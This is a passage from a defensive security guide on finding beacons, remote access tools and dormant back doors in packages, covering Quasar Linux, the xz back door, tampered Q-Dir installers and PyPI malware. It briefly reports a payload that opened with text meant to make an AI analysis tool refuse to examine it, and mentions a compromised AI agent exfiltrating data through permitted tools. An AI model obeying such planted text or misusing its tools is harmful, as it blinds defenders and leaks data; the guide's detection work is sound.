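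That check would have passed a group of malicious npm packages with Alibaba-themed names. OSV's *MAL-2026-11169* (2026), a record dated 28 July 2026 in a public database of malicious packages, covers one of them. Several had the same names as private packages that Alibaba's programmers use. Installing one brought in other packages that each looked harmless but together formed a loader. The loader fetched its instructions from a GitHub repository, then downloaded a program that let the attackers run commands on the machine and copy files from it.

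The download came from a domain that Alibaba's cloud business uses, although The Hacker News describes the domain as masquerading as Alibaba. Security Arsenal's *Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies the source as Alibaba's Object Storage Service, which rents space to customers. Each customer chooses a name for its space, and that name becomes the first part of the address. The attackers chose a name that resembled an Alibaba developer tool. A name lookup would therefore have returned a genuine Alibaba address, and the encrypted connection would have had a genuine certificate. The likely victims were programmers at Alibaba companies, whose machines probably contact that service all day.

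The packages' history was not much help either. One of them, lib-mtop, had been on npm since November 2023 without any working code, and its owner's account published the malicious versions only in March and April 2026. Nobody has established whether the owner turned malicious or someone took over the account.

Other attackers have used rented or free services in the same way. Socket's *StegaBin* describes 26 npm packages that located their command servers, hosted on the commercial web host Vercel, by reading innocent-looking text on Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. An allowlist entry for a shared service should therefore specify the account or storage space that the job needs. If the network equipment can identify only the service's general domain, the entry permits contact with every customer of that service, including any attacker who opens an account.

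### Measuring how regular the connections are

A beacon may contact an address with no bad reputation and send very little data, but its timing can reveal it. The coefficient of variation measures how regular the gaps between connections are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average gap.

Suppose that a machine contacts one address with gaps of 58, 61, 60, 62 and 59 seconds:

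- The average is 60 seconds.
- The gaps differ from it by −2, 1, 0, 2 and −1. The squares of these differences are 4, 1, 0, 4 and 1, which average 2.
- The standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.4 seconds.
- Dividing 1.4 by 60 gives a coefficient of about 0.02.

Now suppose that the gaps are 3, 210, 15, 900 and 42 seconds, as they might be when a person is browsing. The average is 234 seconds and the standard deviation is about 341, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Perfectly regular gaps give 0. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) notes that an exponential distribution, which results when events occur at random and at a constant average rate, gives 1. Because the coefficient is a ratio, it works equally well for a beacon that repeats every minute and one that repeats every hour.

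Real beacons can be even more regular than the first example. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a recording of network traffic from three Windows computers, one of which was infected with IcedID malware. The infected computer contacted its command server more than 69 times, about every 302 seconds, with variations of less than a second, which implies a coefficient of variation well below 0.01. The two clean computers produced much more traffic, so a search for the busiest computer would have picked a clean one.

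One unusual gap can badly distort the coefficient. If the machine in the first example went to sleep for eight hours, the coefficient would rise from 0.02 to about 2.2, and the beacon would look less regular than the browsing. RITA, a free program that searches network logs for beacons, avoids this by using medians and quartiles, which a single extreme value barely affects. One of its measures is the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the gaps' distances from their median. The eight-hour gap would raise this only from 1 second to 1.5. Deliberate random variation is harder to handle because it affects all the gaps.

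Harmless programs can be just as regular, because update checks, clock synchronisation and health reports also run on timers. A low coefficient is therefore only a reason to look up the process and the destination.

Defenders can first filter out known harmless traffic. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) ran 981 harmless programs, recorded the lookups, server names and other patterns that kept recurring, and used them to filter recordings of malware traffic. The filter removed 88.8% of the background connections but also 2.0% of those that mattered for security. That loss may be acceptable for a beacon that repeats hundreds of times, but it is more serious for a theft that needs only one connection.

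### How well detectors perform

Alageel and Maffeis built a detector called EarlyCrow that combines timing with information about lookups, failed requests and the number of machines that contact each destination. On malware families that were not in its training data, it achieved an F1 score of 93%, averaged over malicious and harmless traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.74%. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of threats that the detector catches.

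The kind of malware the detector mainly targeted made up 3.9% of the study's data, probably a far larger share than on an ordinary network. If one connection in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise at least 74 false alarms for each real one.

The French study of Cobalt Strike, from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, used only flow records, without reading any content. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1. Message sizes were especially informative. When the attacker has no orders to give, the planted program's messages have a fixed minimum size, and when it sends stolen files it uploads more than it downloads, the reverse of normal browsing. Parssegny and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of real attacks from 2023. It scored 0.99 on one that imitated jQuery, a disguise it had learned to recognise, and did worse on those with unfamiliar disguises. They had to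 discard connection duration because their simulated attacks ran on a fast virtual network and the harmless traffic came from the real internet, so a detector that used duration would partly have learned to tell the two networks apart.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a detector for household and industrial connected devices that looks for beacons and many other kinds of attack. It flagged 97.46% of the periods that contained an attack and 2.92% of those that did not. The attack-free test lasted 137 minutes, with one judgement a minute, so the detector raised four false alarms. That rate would produce about 42 false alarms a day, which is a lot for a small network, particularly since the system was designed to cut off devices automatically.

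*Whetstones* (2026) reports a test of the coefficient of variation on the timing of events inside a computer, not on network connections. All 15 malicious processes had values below the threshold of 1.5, but so did one of the 15 harmless processes, which was probably running an administrator's script. The irregular example above, at 1.46, would also have fallen just below that threshold. A defender should therefore set the threshold from the network's normal traffic.

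Short recordings can make any timing method fail. Sohail ran RITA on 11 simulated kinds of traffic, including two that imitated regular contact with a command server, and all of them scored zero. Each recording lasted only 60 seconds, and the two imitations each left fewer than 12 connections in the log, too few for RITA to analyse. The short recordings may also explain some of the zeros for AI agents. Sohail attributes these to the irregular pauses while a model computes its next step, but one of the simulated agents sent requests at regular intervals and still scored zero. A program that makes contact every five minutes needs an hour to produce 12 connections, and one that does so every 50 minutes needs ten hours, so it is more sensible to search several days of logs.

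### Undisclosed reports from a robot

The Unitree G1 humanoid robot sends status reports every five minutes, a form of regular contact that the manufacturer built in. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, traced the robot's connections to two processes, one that reports its condition and one that handles updates. Encryption hid the content from anyone watching the network, so they recorded the data inside the robot, just before the software encrypted it. In ten minutes on 9 September 2025, they captured reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each, containing battery readings, the position of the robot's body, the temperature and torque of its joints, memory use and a list of running services.

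The evidence that the robot sent sound and pictures is weaker. The researchers found microphone and camera data on its internal message system, along with software for streaming video to a cloud service. They said their limited inspection could not confirm that any of the data left the robot. The summary of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the longer report on the same work, nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmitted.

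The amount of traffic is also hard to explain. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured about 1.03 megabits a second to one of the servers. Sending a 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds would average only about 0.12 kilobits a second, thousands of times less. Either the higher figure describes a short burst, or the robot sent a lot of data that the researchers did not decode. Flow records from a full day would probably show which explanation is right.

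Unitree replied on 29 September 2025. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company said that its robots work offline by default, connect only when the owner authorises it, and then send basic data such as the serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the owner's region. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the company also said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

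Much of what the researchers captured fits "health status", though most owners wouldn't expect that to include a list of running services. The two sides also disagree about whether the data goes to China, and an IP address alone may not settle this, since a company in one country can run servers in another. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports that no independent audit of the whole robot has resolved the dispute.

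Owners can block outside network contact without waiting for an audit. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. The block has to be permanent because Unitree's G1 robot restores a broken connection within seconds.

### Traffic that a search can miss

A dormant implant makes no connections, so even a perfect recording of network traffic will not reveal it. The same is true of an active implant whose command server is switched off, if it waits for some other signal before trying to connect. When Alageel and Maffeis collected malware for their study, many samples were temporarily inactive, and the researchers had to run them repeatedly in periods between October 2019 and January 2021 until the attackers' servers came back online.

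Stolen data can also leave through a service that the machine is allowed to use. An intruder with a token for GitHub or a cloud storage account can upload files to the same domain that the organisation's own jobs use, and a compromised AI agent could send data through a tool that it is allowed to call. The router's log would show a permitted program contacting a permitted destination. The service's records may be more useful, because they can show which account received the upload. Some cloud services also let a customer block transfers to storage outside the organisation, which would stop a thief from copying a model's weights into a private account on the same service.

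## Searching a machine for remote access tools

A remote access tool can go for weeks without sending any traffic, but it still has to be in the machine's memory or on its disk, and it usually needs a way to start again after a restart. An examiner looks for all of these traces. The order of the work matters because switching the machine off can destroy evidence, and because commands run on a compromised machine can return false results.

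Two tools that researchers described in 2026 call for quite different searches. Trend Micro's *Quasar Linux (QLNX)*, published in May, describes a remote access tool that steals developers' credentials and hides its files and processes from the machine's own commands. The second tool hid very little and relied on looking ordinary. Attackers added it to the installers of two free Windows utilities, Q-Dir and DesktopOK, in the autumn.

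### Collecting evidence in the right order

The examiner first cuts the machine's network connections but leaves it running. The examiner should ideally do this at the switch or the cloud provider's firewall rather than on the machine itself, where a back door in the operating system could keep a connection open. The examiner should also disconnect the baseboard management controller. Some cloud services replace machines that stop responding, so the examiner has to exempt the suspect machine beforehand or the service may delete it.

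Delay helps the attacker because Quasar Linux's 58 commands include one that clears the system logs and one that deletes the tool along with whatever restarts it. The tool can also relay messages through other infected machines, so blocking only the internet connection might not be enough. Isolating the machine doesn't stop an intruder from using stolen tokens elsewhere, either. Gridinsoft's *QLNX RAT Targets Linux Developer and Cloud Credentials* therefore advises teams to first stop using a suspect machine to release software.

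Memory comes next because its contents change constantly and disappear when the power goes off, while most of a disk's contents remain. RFC 3227, an internet guideline published in 2002, recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first. When Quasar Linux starts, it copies itself into memory, runs that copy and deletes the original file. Until its operator installs a way to restart it, the only intact copy may be in memory, and switching off the machine would destroy it. Memory can also contain open connections, recent commands and the key to an encrypted disk.

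Memory is easiest to capture from a virtual machine, because the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can pause the machine and save its memory from outside. On a physical server, the examiner usually has to run a capture program on the suspect machine itself, which overwrites a little of the memory. A large AI server might have two terabytes of memory, which would take more than half an hour to copy at one gigabyte a second. The memory would keep changing during that time, so parts of the copy might be inconsistent. An ordinary capture also leaves out the GPUs' own memory.

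The examiner then copies the disk, including the areas that hold deleted files, using equipment that prevents writing to the original. If data sets and saved models would take days to copy, the examiner should first copy the disk that holds the operating system and installed software. For each copy, the examiner computes a hash, a short value calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.

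The rest of the work takes place on a machine known to be clean, which reads the copies without running any program from them, because ordinary commands on the infected machine can restart the malware. Starting Python was enough in the LiteLLM attacks. With one of Quasar Linux's restart methods, even the command that lists running processes is enough.

### Places where software arranges to restart

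Quasar Linux has seven ways to restart, and its operator can install several on one machine. It marks each entry it creates with the same label to identify it later, so a search for that label would find them. Comparing everything that starts automatically with an approved inventory is more reliable, because the attackers could change the label in the next version. The inventory should come from the scripts that built the machine or from a fresh build, not from the suspect machine.

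| Place | What to list | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Programs that the operating system starts by itself, including those set up for a single user | The services on a fresh build |
| Scheduled jobs | Commands that run at set times, at startup or at login | The team's approved jobs |
| Login keys | The accepted keys for every account, and the setting that tells the machine where to find them | The people and systems entitled to log in |
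| Authentication modules | The code that checks passwords, and any library that the system loads into every program | The hashes of the files in the operating system's official packages |
| Python startup files | `.pth` files, `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py` in every Python environment | A clean installation of the same packages |
| Container images | The hash of each image in use, and any files that changed after the container started | The hash that the team recorded when it approved the image |
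| Cluster-wide jobs | Work that Kubernetes runs on every machine or on a schedule | The configuration files in the team's own repository |

A login key lets an attacker log in and start a program by hand, though it does not restart the program automatically. To check container images and cluster-wide jobs, the examiner has to look beyond the suspect machine. Kubernetes will put a malicious job back on the machine after every cleaning if the job is in the cluster's configuration, and a compromised image will reinfect every container started from it.

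Changes to authentication are easy to overlook because users can still log in as usual. Linux has a file that lists libraries to load into nearly every program. Quasar Linux can use it to load a module that alters password checks to accept a master password built into the malware and record the passwords people type. The attacker can then log in without adding a key or an account, and a user who changed their password would give the attacker the new one. The same file can restart the tool whenever any command runs, so Trend Micro warns that whoever removes the tool must clear the file's entry before stopping the process.

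Sorting files by date may not reveal these libraries, because Quasar Linux copies the dates of genuine system files onto them. Linux also records when a file's properties last changed, and a program cannot set that date in the same way. A library that appears two years old but had its properties changed last week therefore deserves a closer look. The examiner can also check which package installed the library, since every file in the system's library folders should normally belong to a package and the malware's files would not.

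Python startup files deserve particular attention on AI machines. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed an October attack that used them to steal credentials. On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, that ran code from a `.pth` startup file. PyPI removed them in less than an hour, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, a Finnish trade report. Microsoft still told affected developers to rebuild their environments, because reverting to a clean version of the package was not enough.

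Malicious startup code can also remain on a machine after the user uninstalls the package that planted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes one such campaign, which was still active in December. The security company Island, which found the campaign, recommends watching for unexpected startup files and for copies of Python launched from memory. Some harmless packages also install `.pth` files, so the examiner has to read each file or compare it with a clean copy.

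Checking only the command in a scheduled job can mislead an examiner. VPNCentral's *VIPERTUNNEL hides in a fake DLL* describes a task that started Python without naming a script, but Python loaded a tampered `sitecustomize.py` every time it started. Infosecurity Magazine's *HollowFrame Loader Uses Fake Python DLL to Evade Defender* reports another attack, on a law firm, in which the intruders used a genuine copy of `python.exe` that loaded a counterfeit library on starting. They had already set Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows, to ignore the folder they used and any process called `python.exe`. An examiner should therefore check both a program and the libraries beside it, and read the security software's list of exceptions.

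### Approved support tools and unauthorised copies

An examiner who finds a remote support tool that the organisation also uses must work out whether that copy is approved. US agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, published advice on this problem in January 2023. Intruders had used phishing emails to get federal employees to download ScreenConnect and AnyDesk, two commercial remote tools. These were portable copies, which run without installation or administrator rights and so may not appear in a list of installed programs.

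The agencies advised organisations to record which remote tools they use. An organisation can then check a suspicious copy against that record. The agencies also advised searching logs for portable copies and looking for tools that run only in memory. They recommended allowing approved tools to connect only through an approved route, such as the organisation's private network, and blocking the usual connections of other remote tools at the network's edge.

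The tool's settings are usually the most useful thing to compare with the organisation's own copy. Many of these tools store the address of the server that controls them or an identifier for the customer's account, and these values will normally be different in an intruder's copy. The organisation can also check its management console, which should list every machine that its approved copies can reach. If the tool is running on a machine that the console does not list, someone else probably controls that copy.

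Installation records can also show how a copy arrived. An approved copy usually comes through the organisation's software management system, so one that came from a browser download or an email attachment needs an explanation. None of these checks will catch an intruder who has stolen a support worker's password and is using the approved copy. The evidence for that is in the session records, for example a connection at three in the morning that matches no support request.

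### Comparing the live machine with its copies

An examiner can find hidden files and processes by listing them twice, once through the running system and once from a copy of its memory or disk, and looking for differences. This is called cross-view comparison. Microsoft researchers built a tool for it, Strider GhostBuster, in 2005.

Quasar Linux can hide its files and process by intercepting eight standard functions in a shared library that commands use to list files and processes. When a command looks up one of the tool's files, the altered function returns "file not found" or leaves the file out of the list. A clean machine that reads a copy of the disk never loads the altered functions, so it lists the files correctly.

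Suppose that an examiner captures a server's memory at 10:00, lists its files and processes from the command line at 10:40, then captures memory again and copies the disk at 11:00:

| Item | Memory, 10:00 | Live list, 10:40 | Memory or disk copy, 11:00 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process 845, a training job | Present | Present | Present | Normal |
| Process 5120, a backup | Present | Absent | Absent | It finished before 10:40 |
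| Process 2207, named like a part of the kernel | Present | Absent | Present, with the same start time | Something hid it |
| A temporary file | – | Present | Absent | A program deleted it after 10:40 |
| A file in the system's library folder | – | Absent | Present, created nine days earlier | Something hid it |

Process 2207 was running before and after the live list was made, so the list should have included it. Without the second capture, the examiner could not have ruled out that the process had ended before the list was made, as the backup had. The library file had existed for nine days by then, so it should have been on the list too.

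The name of process 2207 is also suspicious. Quasar Linux takes the name of a kernel thread, a task the core of the operating system runs for itself, and sets its own process name in three places so that different commands show the same one. A genuine kernel thread has no program file, but the memory capture would show that this process came from one.

Some differences are harmless. A list made inside a container leaves out most of the host's processes, so the examiner should make it from the host. Attaching a disk to a folder that already contains files hides those files, so they appear only in the copy. Files on network storage appear only in the live list because they are not on the machine's own disk.

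Quasar Linux also contains controls for hiding up to 64 processes, 64 files and 32 network ports through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Trend Micro concludes that the tool hides at the kernel level, but the sample it analyzed lacks the program that would do the hiding, so the operators would have to supply it separately. If they did, even a command with its own copy of the standard functions could return a false list, but a disk copy made on another machine would still show the hidden files.

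### Finding Quasar Linux

Trend Micro discovered Quasar Linux when its automated threat-hunting system flagged an unusual Linux program that few security products detected, not by searching a victim's computer. Analysts then analyzed the program. Masiero reports in *QLNX* that the company cited no specific cases of damage. Trend Micro's analysis shows which traces the tool can leave, but there is no public record of how well a search for them works on a real infected machine.

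A scan for known malware would probably have missed the tool before May. Searching for known hashes may not help much even now, because the tool builds the library it uses to hide on each machine and writes that machine's details into the code, so the file can have a different hash each time. A disk search for the original program could fail because the tool deletes that program. An ordinary process list would show either a name like a kernel process's or nothing, and the local logs might be empty.

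Better evidence would be an unfamiliar entry in the file that lists the libraries Linux loads into every program, a system library that no package installed, or a difference between the live list and the copies. VPNCentral's *Quasar Linux RAT targets developer workstations with fileless execution and rootkit features* reports that the security company GuardSix recommends system logs, audit records and monitoring for changed files. These records are much more useful if the machine sends them to another computer as it writes them, so that the command that clears logs can't reach them. They could show that a compiler ran on a server where nothing should be compiled.

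### The tampered Q-Dir and DesktopOK installers

Jomadkar, Patil and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft investigated the Windows case in *Unpacking the SoftwareOK attack chain*. SoftwareOK is the website that distributes both utilities. The malicious files came from the official download page and through the programs' own updates. The files opened the genuine utility, as the user expected, while downloading a remote access tool written in Python and a private copy of Python to run it.

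TecnoAndroid's *Q Dir e DesktopOK*, an Italian news report, says that the business version of Microsoft Defender began flagging suspicious files from Q-Dir on 9 November. Three days later, the researcher Bert de Jong reported a Q-Dir installer that was unsigned and about twice the normal size. The developer maintained that there was no virus and released a new version to fix what he called a false positive. Administrators of a download site tested the program on several machines and could not reproduce the infection, probably because the site was not serving the malicious file at the time or was serving it only to some users.

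The strongest evidence in AhnLab's *Software Supply Chain Attack via the Official SoftwareOK Website* (2026) was that the hashes of some downloaded installers did not match those on the official download page. The company listed 17 malicious files across five versions of the two programs. A scanner with the hash of only one could have missed the other 16, but comparing each file's hash with the genuine one would have caught them all. The comparison worked only because the attackers had not also replaced the posted hashes.

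Many victims would never have seen the download page. In one case, a package manager updated Q-Dir silently, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *SoftwareOK Attack Chain Delivers Python RAT and Native Backdoor*.

The malware kept its files in a folder called DeviceSync, usually inside one named after Microsoft. To restart, it used either a scheduled task with a name like Microsoft Edge's or an entry in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, so an examiner who checked only for the task could have missed some infected machines. The names were plausible, but there was no reason for a browser task to start Python from a data folder, and an approved inventory would have included neither the task nor the registry entry.

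Other reasonable checks could have missed the malware. IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (2026) notes that the visible program carried its developer's valid signature, so checking the signature on that program instead of the installer would have found nothing wrong. An inventory of ordinary Python installations could have overlooked the private copy. Searching by filename was unreliable because the same malicious file appeared under at least three names. Cross-view comparison probably would not have helped, because the published accounts describe misleading names but no altered file or process lists.

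On some machines, the operators used the Python tool to install a second back door, a Windows program with its own command servers. ThreatRoundup's *The Q-Dir Supply Chain Hack Left a Second Backdoor Behind* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's findings, says that this program kept running after someone removed the Python tool. It loaded its main code into memory and ran add-ons in short-lived processes, so a single process list could easily miss them. Someone who searched only for the signs of the Python tool given in AhnLab's November report could have declared such a machine clean.

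The operators also typed commands by hand. They searched for Python packages used to run language models, build applications with them and track experiments, including vLLM, LangChain and MLflow. That suggests an interest in AI machines, though Microsoft has not established what they wanted. They also checked for ToDesk, a commercial remote control program, and may have been looking for another way in. An examiner who finds ToDesk on an affected machine should therefore review its sessions.

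The malware delivered through the official Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads compared the running processes with a list of 1,206 names belonging to security products and reported any matches. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Trojanize Official Q-Dir and DesktopOK Downloads to Deliver Remote Access Malware* (2026), this could help the attackers choose later malware that the victim's security product would not detect. A clean scan from that product is therefore weaker evidence than a clean scan from a different product run on a copy of the disk.

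### When the kernel or firmware is compromised

A compromised kernel can falsify the results of a live search, even when the examiner uses trusted programs. It can also affect a memory capture made on the running machine. Capturing memory through the hypervisor avoids relying on the suspect kernel, but the hypervisor itself must be trustworthy.

Removing the disk and reading it on a clean machine also avoids the suspect kernel, but a firmware back door may be stored elsewhere, such as in a memory chip on the motherboard or in the baseboard management controller. The disk's own firmware could also return false data to the clean machine. To check the firmware, an examiner can read the chips with separate equipment and compare their contents with the manufacturer's files, or use hardware attestation if the machine supports it.

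## Finding dormant back doors in packages and compiled programs

Searches of the network and the machine can miss a dormant back door, so the examiner also has to read the code or run it. Comparisons are the best place to start because they take little effort and don't require running the code.

### Comparing a package with its public source

Most Python packages have public source code on a site such as GitHub, but PyPI distributes a separate file that the publisher uploads, and the two need not match. The examiner unpacks both and looks for files that differ or appear in only one. Even pip's download command can run a package's build script, so fetching the file directly from the registry is safer.

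This comparison would probably have exposed the extra startup file in LiteLLM's March compromise. In October, the result would have depended on which repository was used. The pipeline took its code from an impostor's repository, so a comparison with that one would have found nothing wrong.

An examiner can compare a fake package with the original it imitates. An analyst at Austria's national response team, CERT.at (2025), did this with a package called aiohappyeyeball and quickly found unfamiliar lines that seemed to load a file. The file had a name that suggested compiled Python, but the analyst determined that its unreadable contents were not real Python bytecode.

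The comparison has to include data files. In January 2026, attackers published two packages, spellcheckerpy and spellcheckpy, that posed as the work of the developer behind pyspellchecker, a genuine spelling checker, and linked to that developer's real repository. Eriksen explains in *Malicious PyPI Packages spellcheckpy and spellcheckerpy Deliver Python RAT* that the payload was an extra entry in the compressed list of Basque word frequencies. It downloaded a remote access tool that contacted its command server every five seconds. Unpacking the Basque file and comparing it with the genuine one would have revealed the entry.

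Some differences between a published package and its source repository are harmless, because publishing tools add version numbers and generated files. Compiled files are harder to compare because the repository usually has only their source. To check them, the examiner needs a reproducible build, which always produces identical files from the same source.

### The xz back door

The attack on xz exploited these harmless differences. xz is a compression program whose library is part of nearly every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in February and March 2024 published two releases that contained a back door.

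The payload was in the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. The script that extracted it was only in the release archive. The script added the payload to the library only when someone built a package for certain common types of Linux. On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loaded this library indirectly. The back door stayed dormant until a login attempt contained a command signed with the attacker's private key.

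Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script. But release archives for this kind of project normally contain many generated files that are not in the repository, so an extra one did not look strange.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while measuring the performance of a database. Login attempts were using too much processor time, and failed ones took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March 2024, before the compromised releases had reached most stable versions of Linux. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) counts the xz back door among several that people uncovered through manual inspection and luck.

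Nobody without the attacker's key could have triggered the back door in a test, but its preparatory code ran whenever the login program started, which caused the delay. It is therefore worth timing how long each version of a program takes to start and to do a standard task, and investigating any unexplained change. A better-written back door might not have caused a noticeable delay.

### Comparing each release with the last

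The first three versions of the fake spelling checkers decoded the payload but did not run it. Version 1.2.0 of spellcheckpy, published on 21 January, added the instruction to run it. Comparing that version with the previous one would have drawn attention to the new instruction. Together, the two packages had a little over 1,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News.

An isolated test of the earlier versions, however long, would have found no harmful behaviour because they had no instruction to run the payload. That result would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether the next version was safe. Approval should therefore apply to a specific version of a package, not to its name.

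Some attackers rely on people approving packages by name. GitLab's *Une campagne imitant Shai-Hulud cible les développeurs Python via le typosquatting PyPI* (2026) describes look-alikes of the popular packages Flask, Requests and NumPy. The attacker first published clean versions numbered to match the latest official releases, waited until PyPI had listed them without incident, and then released versions containing a worm.

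Reading every change is impractical when an update alters thousands of lines. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily that compares what two versions do when they run. It relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs:

1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. These sets of requests define normal behaviour.
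2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and looks for inputs that produce a set of requests outside the normal ones.
3. It runs each such input on the old version. If the old version makes the same requests, the update did not cause the behaviour, and Lily ignores it.
4. For the inputs that remain, it lists the changed lines of code that led to the unusual requests.

A back door in vsFTPd, a file server, fits this method well. In 2011, attackers replaced the official download with a version that opened a command line with full administrator rights to anyone who logged in with a certain string as the username. Ordinary logins never opened that command line.

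In a test on 13 malicious code changes and 50 malicious full releases, Lily detected 90% of back doors in the code changes, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and 83% of those in the releases, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. At 4.3%, a Linux distribution that checked 1,000 harmless updates would get about 43 false alarms. That might be manageable, since each report narrowed the manual review to less than a dozen lines.

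Lily cannot find a back door that was already in the version it starts from, and it can find a newer one only if it comes across the trigger. Fuzzers can often work out a fixed password from the way a program checks it, but they could not have forged the signature that the xz back door required. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful back door must make requests to the operating system. That is probably true of a back door that opens a command line, but one in an inference engine could change an answer without making any unusual request.

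### Code that runs on installation or import

If there is no trustworthy version for comparison, the examiner can start with code that runs automatically when a package is installed or imported. Cisco Talos notes that malicious packages can execute a payload during installation. Others wait until a program imports them, as did a malicious downloader in durabletask, a genuine Microsoft package. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, reports that the downloader suppressed its own error messages, so a developer would have seen nothing, and that it ran only on Linux, so a test on Windows would not have triggered it.

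The examiner should read the installation scripts, the files that Python runs on import and any startup files, looking for places where the package turns data into code. Typical signs are a long block of unreadable text, a function that decodes or decompresses it, and an instruction that runs the result. These signs are common in malware. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that 77% of 2,961 distinct malicious PyPI packages ran code generated at run time. But some companies scramble legitimate code to prevent copying, so the examiner still has to find out what the decoded code does, without running it on an important machine.

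Searching only Python files can miss malicious code. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes a June 2026 campaign that targeted AI and bioinformatics packages. Some of them started the payload from a compiled extension, a file of machine code that Python loads on import. The payload began with text apparently meant to make an AI analysis tool refuse to analyze it. If a tool refuses to examine a file, the examiner should record the file as unexamined, not as clean.

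### Running a package in isolation

The examiner can also run the package in a virtual machine that has no real credentials, and record every file the package changes, program it starts and address it contacts. Fake credentials are useful bait because a harmless package should not need to read them.

The test should go beyond installation and import. In the PyFEX collection, about 19% of the malicious packages had code that ran only when a program called a particular function. Similarly, the final version of spellcheckpy ran its payload only when a program created a spelling checker, so a test that only imported the package would have missed it. Eriksen's report says at one point that the payload ran on import, but the code reproduced in the report does not do this.

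Malware may also check whether it is in a test environment. Wang and colleagues found that 59% of the packages either did this or put their harmful code where a normal test would not reach it. Old malware can also appear harmless because its command server has gone offline and the program crashes when it gets no reply.

PyFEX, the tool built by Wang and colleagues, deals with these problems by changing Python itself. When the program reaches a condition, such as a check on the amount of memory, PyFEX follows both branches. When an operation fails, it substitutes a made-up result and continues. It then calls every function that has not yet run. Following every branch could require a huge number of processes, so PyFEX merges branches where they rejoin. One malicious package, disguised as a calculator, had 10,405 conditions in a single function, and PyFEX analyzed it with at most three processes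 running at once.

The DevGating campaign, which the security company Island made public on 2 December 2026, would probably defeat even this approach. The attackers encrypted the payload and used as the key the name of a module in requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. The malware could get the key only if the running program had already loaded that module. A tool that forced the code to run through both branches of a condition would still have lacked the key and got only unreadable data.

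The attackers also split the harmful code between two packages from separate accounts. In the latest pair, mailreader was a working mail parser with the payload in what looked like a settings file. The file was a pickle, a Python format for saved data that can contain code, and the second package, confext, contained the code that opened it. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) cites Island's explanation that neither package contained the whole attack. A scanner that examined only mailreader would have found a program reading its own settings, and one that examined only confext would have found a general tool for reading settings.

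Infosecurity Magazine reports that Island recommends running tests with common libraries already loaded and reviewing each package together with the ones it installs. An examiner who knows which project will use the package can also test it in a copy of that project, with the same libraries loaded in the same order. This would have supplied the key if the project used the requests library, but it would not reveal a back door that waits for a date next year.

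### How well package scanners perform

Wang and colleagues tested several scanners on their 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones. They reported precision, the share of alarms that were real. Because the two groups were the same size, it is possible to work out roughly what share of the harmless packages each scanner flagged:

| Scanner | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged (calculated) |
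|---|---|---|
| PyFEXScan, which has a language model judge what PyFEX records | 99.9% | about 1% |
| MalGuard | 89.5% | about 5% |
| EA4MP | 86.0% | about 8% |
| Package Analysis, with GPT-5 as judge | 83.8% | about 6% |
| GuardDog | 77.0% | about 12% |
| Bandit4Mal | 71.8% | about 14% |
| Package Analysis, isolated run only, with GPT-5 as judge | 45.2% | about 45% |

The last scanner flagged harmless packages as often as malicious ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish between them. This is a poor result for ordinary isolated testing, and the test used known malware.

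The test results for PyFEXScan may overstate its performance. Its developers removed 112 packages from the original collection because they were not malicious, and the collection's maintainers agreed. But the developers found these by checking packages their own tool had missed, so removing them may have raised its score more than the scores of other tools. In three months of real use, PyFEXScan examined 50,427 PyPI packages and found 212 previously unreported malicious ones. If it flagged harmless packages at the same rate as in the test, it would also have raised about 450 false alarms.

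The false-positive rate depends heavily on the packages and the settings. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* cites earlier studies that found rates of 15% to 30% for PyPI scanners. MalGuard's rate was about 5% in the comparison above, but about 0.05% in its makers' trial on new PyPI uploads.

An organisation that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a more sensitive scanner than PyPI can. When Montaruli and colleagues monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company, they set their detector to a false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate they used for PyPI. The detector raised an average of 1.24 false alarms a day.

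### Reverse-engineering compiled programs with AI

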